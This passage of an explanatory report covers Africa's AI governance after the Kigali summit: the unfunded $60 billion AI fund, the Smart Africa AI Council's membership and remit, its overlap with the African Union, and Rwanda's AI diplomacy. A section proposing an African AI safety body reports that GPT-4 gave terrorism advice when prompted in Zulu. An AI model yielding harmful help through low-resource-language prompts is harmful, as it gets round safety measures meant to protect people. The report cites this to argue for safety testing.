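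The promised fund would be nearly 800 times the $76.5 million cost of Rwanda's National AI Policy. If the 52 signatory states shared it equally, each would receive about $1.15 billion, or 15 times the cost of Rwanda's policy.

Governments would find it hard to supply much of the money. News Ghana, citing the African Development Bank (AfDB), put average public debt in Africa at 66 per cent of GDP in 2024, with more than 20 countries in debt distress or at high risk of it. Donald Kaberuka, a former president of the bank, argued at the summit that the world has no shortage of capital for AI. According to Gomera (2025) in *The Promise and Challenge of AI for Africa*, the difficulty is directing it to Africa from places with a surplus, such as the pension funds of ageing countries. Darlington Akogo, who runs the Ghanaian health company minoHealth AI Labs, met venture capitalists in Kigali who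 were looking for investments. Akogo told African Business that the high cost of running AI projects in Africa sometimes put them off. A fund could take on some of that risk, but it would first need money of its own.

Two other schemes are easy to confuse with the Africa AI Fund:

- The AfDB and UNDP launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in Nairobi in February 2026. It aims to mobilise up to $10 billion and create 40 million jobs by 2035, according to eTrade for all's *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* (2026). By October its sponsors were moving it into delivery, as reported by Whitehead (2026), in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Initiative From Launch to Delivery*.
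- Akinwumi Adesina, another former AfDB president, has suggested an Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund of $10 billion, as the core of a larger $50 billion plan, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*. This was still a proposal in November 2026.

Neither counts towards the $60 billion. If anything, Adesina's proposal suggests that Africa still needed a large AI fund 19 months after the Kigali summit.

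### Progress on the other promises

The African AI Scientific Panel was meant to bring together experts from Africa and its diaspora to advise policymakers. Etyang called it a "brain trust" for African AI. No member list or published work from the panel is known as of December 2026, so the panel is most safely treated as an endorsed idea.

Compute has seen more activity, but private companies started it. Shortly before the summit, Cassava announced that it would put NVIDIA's AI processors in its South African data centres by June 2025, and later in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. African Business quoted attendees who saw this as real progress on the continent's biggest problem. It may lower costs for African startups, but it is a commercial project that predates the declaration, not the shared public infrastructure that governments promised. Rwanda was not among the five countries. Gomera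 of UNDP warned that a Rwandan company could still have trouble accessing its own data if the servers were in Kenya or South Africa.

The knowledge-sharing platform has not appeared under that name. The closest later work is a model AI policy that Smart Africa was preparing for African governments. The Carnegie Endowment, which helped with a workshop on it, expected the policy to launch at Smart Africa's summit in Conakry, Guinea, in November 2025. A model policy could help ministries that are starting from nothing, but the declaration also called for shared best practices and tools for regulatory sandboxes.

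The regional hubs have the clearest funding. CIPESA reported that, besides paying for Rwanda's hub, the Gates Foundation planned in April 2025 to set up similar centres in Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal within a year. But the money comes from the foundation's own programme and would probably have come without the declaration, since Ingabire signed the Rwandan agreement at the same summit.

At the close of the event, Rugege asked participants to report on progress the next time they met. In August 2025, Okolo wrote that the organisers were preparing a second summit. No date has been made public, and there is no sign that the summit had taken place by December 2026.

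### Support and criticism

Supporters valued the summit partly because Africa was hosting it. Bilal Mateen, chief AI officer at the health organisation PATH, told African Business that there were only so many summits the G7 countries could hold "before you ask: what about the rest of the world?" Shikoh Gitau, chief executive of Qhala, which helped to produce the declaration, argued that it was timely because African AI work was fragmented and short of money. Partnership on AI, a non-profit with members from industry and civil society, welcomed the shared objectives and hoped that the scientific panel would help African countries take part in global AI governance.

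A vague declaration was arguably the best available first step, since fifty-two governments with very different budgets and legal systems would have struggled to agree on binding rules in two days. In *The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, Backer (2025) thought the framework might give African states room to develop AI that the larger powers did not entirely dominate. The article also quotes Steve Mbego of CIO Africa, who called the declaration bold and comprehensive but "very, very fluffy in parts". The two views are compatible, but the case for starting with a vague declaration weakens the longer the details take.

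Menzi Ndhlovu, a political analyst in Cape Town, doubted whether Africa should concentrate on AI while many places lacked adequate electricity and telephone networks. Gomera said a mid-sized data centre uses as much electricity as 50,000 homes. Gomera still favoured investing in AI, but only for problems as serious as food security and disease.

Okolo (2025), in *AI is not Africa's savior*, made a related criticism of technosolutionism, the belief that technology can cure social problems. At a session sponsored by Google, Sand Technologies and the African Leadership University, participants received a report claiming that AI was "the Only Way to Transform Critical Sectors in Sub-Saharan Africa". Okolo noted that technology companies have an interest in such claims because they hope to sell AI to African governments. Okolo recommended smaller models that run on phones and other local devices,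 because these models need less computing power and depend less on a reliable connection.

Okolo did not reject investment in AI. Power stations, internet access and better schools would still be useful if enthusiasm for AI faded, which partly answers Ndhlovu's objection. The concern was that governments would neglect these needs wherever AI did not require them. This concern applies even if AI is very capable, because a good diagnostic tool cannot treat a patient if the nearest clinic has no medicine.

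Okolo also noticed that few European and North American development agencies attended, and linked this to Rwanda's conflict with the Democratic Republic of the Congo. This was a personal observation, and Okolo did not say the conflict was why the Congolese government did not sign. If the link is real, holding the summit in Kigali may have made it harder to attract some of the donors the fund would need.

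Civil society groups were more concerned about who makes the decisions. CIPESA (2025) worked with Mozilla, the feminist technology group Pollicy and others on a joint statement to African leaders and the summit's organisers. The statement, which had 25 signatories when CIPESA published it, called for decent AI jobs, public participation in AI governance, and resources for inclusive AI development. Mitchell Baker, a co-founder of Mozilla, heard complaints at the summit that Western funders had too much influence over its direction. The Gates Foundation's support for the declaration gives those complaints some basis, although there is no evidence that the foundation dictated the text.

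The organisers have not published a reply to the joint statement. The declaration partly meets the demand for participation, since it mentions civil society among the groups whose experts the Africa AI Council would draw on, but it does not reserve any seats for civil society.

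## The Africa AI Council and Rwanda's influence beyond its borders

The Africa AI Council is further along than the fund or the scientific panel in the Africa Declaration, because it has members and they have met. Smart Africa created it to advise African governments on AI, and Ingabire holds one of its 15 seats.

### From announcement to first meeting

Smart Africa announced the Council three times in nine months, first in Rabat on 4 February 2025. Benamara (2025), in *Smart Africa Forms AI Council to Shape Africa’s AI Future*, already described the Council as established and expected the 15 members to be unveiled at the Kigali summit.

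On 3 April, the first day of the summit, Smart Africa's steering committee approved the Council's creation (Njoya, 2025, *40 African Nations Unite to Form AI Council*). The committee also told the secretariat to consult member states and bring an operating plan to the Transform Africa Summit, then due in Kigali in July (CIO Africa, *Smart Africa Endorses Africa AI Council*).

In November 2025, seven months later than first planned, Smart Africa's board formally established the Council and named its members. An open call for nominations, which closed on 12 September, took up some of that time. allAfrica reported that the call drew more than 400 applications from 57 nationalities. The African Union Commission, the AU's executive arm, and the ITU helped Smart Africa choose the members.

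The Council first met in person around the start of March 2026, on the sidelines of the Mobile World Congress, a telecoms trade fair in Barcelona.

### Members and working groups

| Type of member | Who they are |
| --- | --- |
| Ministers (7) | Sid Ali Zerrouki (Algeria), Boukar Michel (Chad), William Kabogo (Kenya), Bosun Tijani (Nigeria), Paula Ingabire (Rwanda), Cina Lawson (Togo), Tatenda Mavetera (Zimbabwe) |
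| Company executives (4) | Alex Okosi (Google), Akua Gyekye (Microsoft), Yasser Shaker (Orange), Karim Beguir (InstaDeep) |
| Other independent members (4) | Paulin Basinga (Gates Foundation), Chenai Chair (Masakhane African Languages Hub), Vukosi Marivate (University of Pretoria), Walid Naffati (the news outlet Tunisie Haut Débit) |

Smart Africa calls all eight non-ministers independent, although half of them work for technology or telecoms companies. Marivate also co-founded an AI company, Lelapa AI. The announcement gave no terms of office and left open whether a minister who loses a cabinet post also loses the seat.

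The Council has six working groups, on infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance. These closely match the first six areas of the Africa Declaration.

On 1 December 2026 Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance, partners for six years in a network of data policymakers, launched the AI Leaders Collective to help the working groups. Officials, researchers, companies and others will work in short "sprints", each on a single question from one group's priorities. Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026) suggests that the results should be easier to track than broad declarations, but that will be true only if Smart Africa publishes the questions and the answers. The announcement did not give dates for the first sprints or explain how participants would be chosen.

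### What the Council can do and who pays for it

The Council can only make recommendations, which would have to go through several other bodies to become law. For example, if the governance group drafted a rule on how hospitals should buy AI systems and the Council adopted it, Smart Africa could take the rule to its separate councils of ICT ministers, regulators and IT agencies, or to the heads of state on its board. Each government would still have to write its own policy or bill, and in most countries parliament would have to approve any new legal duty on companies.

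The seven ministers on the Council could shorten this process because their ministries would do much of the drafting. Smart Africa's model AI policy is another possible route. Smart Africa's Lacina Koné said at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting, that national policies should fit together without being identical (IGF transcript, *AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape*, 2025).

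As of December 2026, the Council has no publicly known recommendations, work plan or minutes. After the Barcelona meeting, a Smart Africa director described progress on coordinated policy, capacity building and partnerships, but *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council’s First In-Person Meeting* (Wolfenden, 2026) mentions no document or decision.

The Council's only known funding is start-up money from the Gates Foundation. Benamara reported that Qhala, the Kenyan company that helped produce the Africa Declaration, had raised it to support work on the Council's strategic plan. Qhala and C4IR Rwanda were also to help set up the secretariat. Benamara did not give the amount, and Smart Africa has not published a budget for the Council. The foundation helped pay for planning a body on which its Africa director, Basinga, now sits. This is common enough in development work,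 but Smart Africa could reduce concern about conflicts of interest by publishing the grant and the Council's rules on such conflicts.

### Smart Africa and the African Union

Smart Africa and the African Union both advise governments on national AI policy, compute, data and skills. The Carnegie Endowment lists two continental frameworks, the AU Continental AI Strategy and Smart Africa's AI Blueprint. It treats the AU strategy as the "anchor" because it covers all 55 AU members.

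The African Union (AU) and Smart Africa have plenty of formal cooperation. The AU Commission co-chairs Smart Africa's steering committee, and the Africa Declaration places the Council under that committee's leadership. The AU credited Olivier Gakwaya, a Smart Africa employee, as a contributor to its strategy. Smart Africa describes itself as endorsed by the AU, as in allAfrica's *Smart Africa Chief Lacina Koné to Speak At Pan African Ai Summit* (2026). Koné, Smart Africa's chief, told the Internet Governance Forum that the Council's work had to align with the AU strategy.

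The AU, however, has continued to build its own AI programme. On 17 February 2026, about two weeks before the Council met in Barcelona, the AU Commission signed an agreement with Google on AI, digital and cloud infrastructure (African Union, 2026). Lerato Mataboge signed as commissioner for infrastructure and energy, an office that also has a seat on Smart Africa's board. The Council has an infrastructure group and a member who is a Google executive, so the two efforts could easily duplicate each other.

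The AU also has its own expert group on AI, with a mandate centred on peace, security and governance. The African Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI* says that the group has a four-year term and reports every six months, which is more than Smart Africa has disclosed about its Council. The group's chairperson, Samson Itodo, briefed ministers in April 2026 at a session of the Peace and Security Council, the AU body that deals with conflicts (African Union Peace and Security Council, 2026). Dersso and Habu (2026), in *From Optimism to AI Realism*, connect the Peace and Security Council's work to a more cautious mood, as AI has spread faster than its safeguards.

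Scholars who discuss the two organisations mostly see cooperation. *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (2025), a survey across several countries, calls Smart Africa's work complementary to the AU strategy. The Bennett School at Cambridge (2025) is more critical. It examined 99 policy documents and found overlapping drafts and fragmented coordination on AI at the AU level, but these findings don't show rivalry with Smart Africa. No official has publicly described the two as rivals. The more likely problem is that a small ministry receives similar advice from both and has too few staff to act on it.

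### The case for an African AI safety body

In May 2025, before the Council had members, Wiaterek and colleagues argued that it should address AI's safety and security as well as its economic use. They expected harm from advanced AI to be more severe in Africa, and thought individual countries would need a year or more to build their own expertise. Their example was GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which offered advice on committing terrorism when prompted in Zulu. Newer models may behave differently, but only regular testing in African languages would show whether they do.

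Wiaterek and colleagues proposed that the Council first bring together African experts in a temporary working group. The group would draft a common African position on AI risks, advise the Council and represent it at international meetings. The Council would then arrange for a permanent regional task force to check whether AI systems used in Africa met its safety standards. They suggested building on existing centres such as the ILINA Program and the Wits MIND Institute. As countries set up their own safety units, the task force would become a place for them to share findings.

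Pooling this work makes sense because many African languages cross borders and few governments could afford their own testing team. The task force would still need access to the models and a way to make developers fix the problems it found. Having Google and Microsoft on the Council might help with access, but they would have a conflict of interest if the task force tested their products.

The Council has not publicly created either body. None of its six working groups is specifically about safety. The governance group could cover safety, since its remit includes regulation and standards, but there is no public evidence that it has. This fits a wider pattern. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) analysed 35 official speeches and statements, along with the AI strategies of twelve African countries and the AU. It found that monitoring systems and international commitments on longer-term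 risks were largely absent.

Most African governments have no seat in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that test advanced AI. Kenya was a founding member in November 2024, but it represents only itself there, and Rwanda was not among the founders. One argument for the working group, which was proposed six months later, went too far in claiming that Africa was excluded from the network's discussions.

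Other groups have started to fill the gap. The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, launched an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security on 28 September 2025, according to the university's *UCT launches African Hub to lead AI safety and governance debates* (2025). The hub has British and Canadian public funding, and its research includes how AI harms women and girls. As a research and training centre, it cannot negotiate for governments.

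Samuel Segun of the Global Center led the drafting of *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), a white paper that would instead give the African Union the central role. The paper proposes an annual forum on AI safety and security for all 55 member states, with a mandate of at least ten years. The forum would reach more governments than Smart Africa does, but an annual meeting could not do the regular testing that Wiaterek and colleagues want.

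### Rwanda's wider AI diplomacy

Rwanda has taken part in the main international discussions of AI safety since they began. It was one of three African countries, with Kenya and Nigeria, to sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023. Wiaterek and colleagues note that representatives of the same three countries advised on the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which assesses evidence on risks from general-purpose AI. As an adviser, Rwanda could comment on the report but did not write its findings.

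Rwandan policymakers also belong to the Africa-Asia AI Policymaker Network, with colleagues from South Africa, Ghana, Kenya, Uganda, Indonesia and India. The network held a closed-door discussion of AI infrastructure, regulation and safety at the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *GCG Annual Report* (2026).

Kagame's most prominent role is as co-chair of the AI for Good Global Commission, alongside Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce. The commission was due to launch in Geneva in July 2026. allAfrica's *Kagame Says Investing in Africa's AI Solutions a Win for Everyone* (2026) reports 44 founding members, including the presidents of Estonia and Iceland and the heads of NVIDIA and Amazon. The members are meant to find practical ways to build trust in AI and widen access to it. Whitehead's *Africa Takes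 Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission* (2026) reports that Africa has eight of the seats.

The co-chairmanship gives Kagame direct access to the people who sell the chips and cloud services that Rwanda lacks. It also builds on existing contacts, since the commission's vice-chair, ITU secretary-general Doreen Bogdan-Martin, already sits on the Smart Africa board under Kagame. But there is no public sign yet that the commission has brought Rwanda money or computing power.

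Ingabire has also pursued agreements with individual countries. She met Egypt's communications minister, Raafat Hindi, in Cairo on 29 June 2026, and the two sides planned to draft an agreement on AI cooperation (Whitehead, 2026, *Rwanda and Egypt to draft AI cooperation agreement after Cairo talks*). No signed text was public by December.

In September 2026 Prime Minister Justin Nsengiyumva proposed three questions to test whether a country takes part in the AI economy or is only a market for it, according to Whitehead's *'A Market, Not a Participant'* (2026). Rwanda is somewhere in between, since it is developing its own tools in Kinyarwanda but depends on foreign computing power and models.

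### Two objections to Rwanda's leadership

One objection is that governments and companies dominate the Africa AI Council while the public has little say. Ministers and company executives hold 11 of the 15 seats, and no member represents a trade union or a women's rights organisation. At the Internet Governance Forum, Neema Iyer, founder of the Ugandan group Pollicy, listed trade unions, women's rights organisations, journalists and researchers among the groups missing from discussions of AI policy. She was speaking about African AI policy in general, months before Smart Africa named the council's members. She also wanted civil society to track who funds AI in Africa and to have a role when governments buy it.

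Smart Africa can reply that anyone could apply, and that the Council includes a researcher, a news editor and the director of an African-language project. Ministers are useful because they can act on its advice. Koné also argued that Africa needs private money for AI, and noted that mobile operators already own data centres on the continent. These are good reasons to consult companies, but weaker reasons to give them seats on a body that advises governments on regulation, especially when Google and Microsoft have products to sell to those governments. Publishing the Council's advice and inviting comments on drafts would answer much of the criticism without changing the membership.

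Critics gained another forum in October 2026, when a separate body, the Africa Public Interest AI Council, appeared. According to Njaaga, in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*, it will advise governments on public participation, local languages and data ownership. Whitehead (2026), in *New Continental Council to Scrutinise AI’s Impact on Democracy in Africa*, reports that it will also look at AI's effects on democracy before Kenya's 2027 election. It too is advisory, so its influence will depend on whether ministers listen.

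The other objection concerns Rwanda's conflict with the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Okolo observed that few Western development agencies attended the Kigali summit, which is the conflict's clearest link to AI governance. Any damage the conflict did to Rwanda's standing with other governments and technology companies was limited, since 52 states signed the declaration and Kagame became co-chair of a global commission 15 months later.

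### Rwanda compared with larger African countries

| Country | Seat on the Africa AI Council | Other positions in AI governance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rwanda | Minister | Chairs Smart Africa's board; co-chairs the AI for Good Global Commission |
| Kenya | Minister | Founding member of the network of AI safety institutes |
| Nigeria | Minister | Has a minister on the AI for Good Global Commission |
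| Egypt | None | Chaired an earlier AU working group on AI |
| South Africa | No minister, but one academic | Held the G20 presidency in 2025; home of the AI safety hub in Cape Town |

Rwanda holds more leadership positions than its size would suggest. But Tech Policy Press' *Africa is writing AI rules faster than the world notices* argues that regulatory influence tends to follow market size and control of infrastructure. Rwanda is the weakest of the five countries on both. A technology company might change a product to keep its customers in Nigeria, which has more than 200 million people, but it would have much less reason to do so for Rwanda, which has about 14 million. Cassava plans to put AI data centres in the other four countries but not in Rwanda.

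Rwanda's influence comes from hosting meetings and chairing organisations, and much of it depends on Kagame and Ingabire personally. That influence is weaker inside the African Union. In February 2026 the AU Assembly made Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, its champion for AI and digital health, according to Africa CDC, the AU's public health agency.

Regional rules may be a more realistic goal than continental ones. *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the Community's ministers had a draft AI strategy before them in November 2026. Kenya and Rwanda are members, but so are Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, two of the countries missing from the Kigali declaration.
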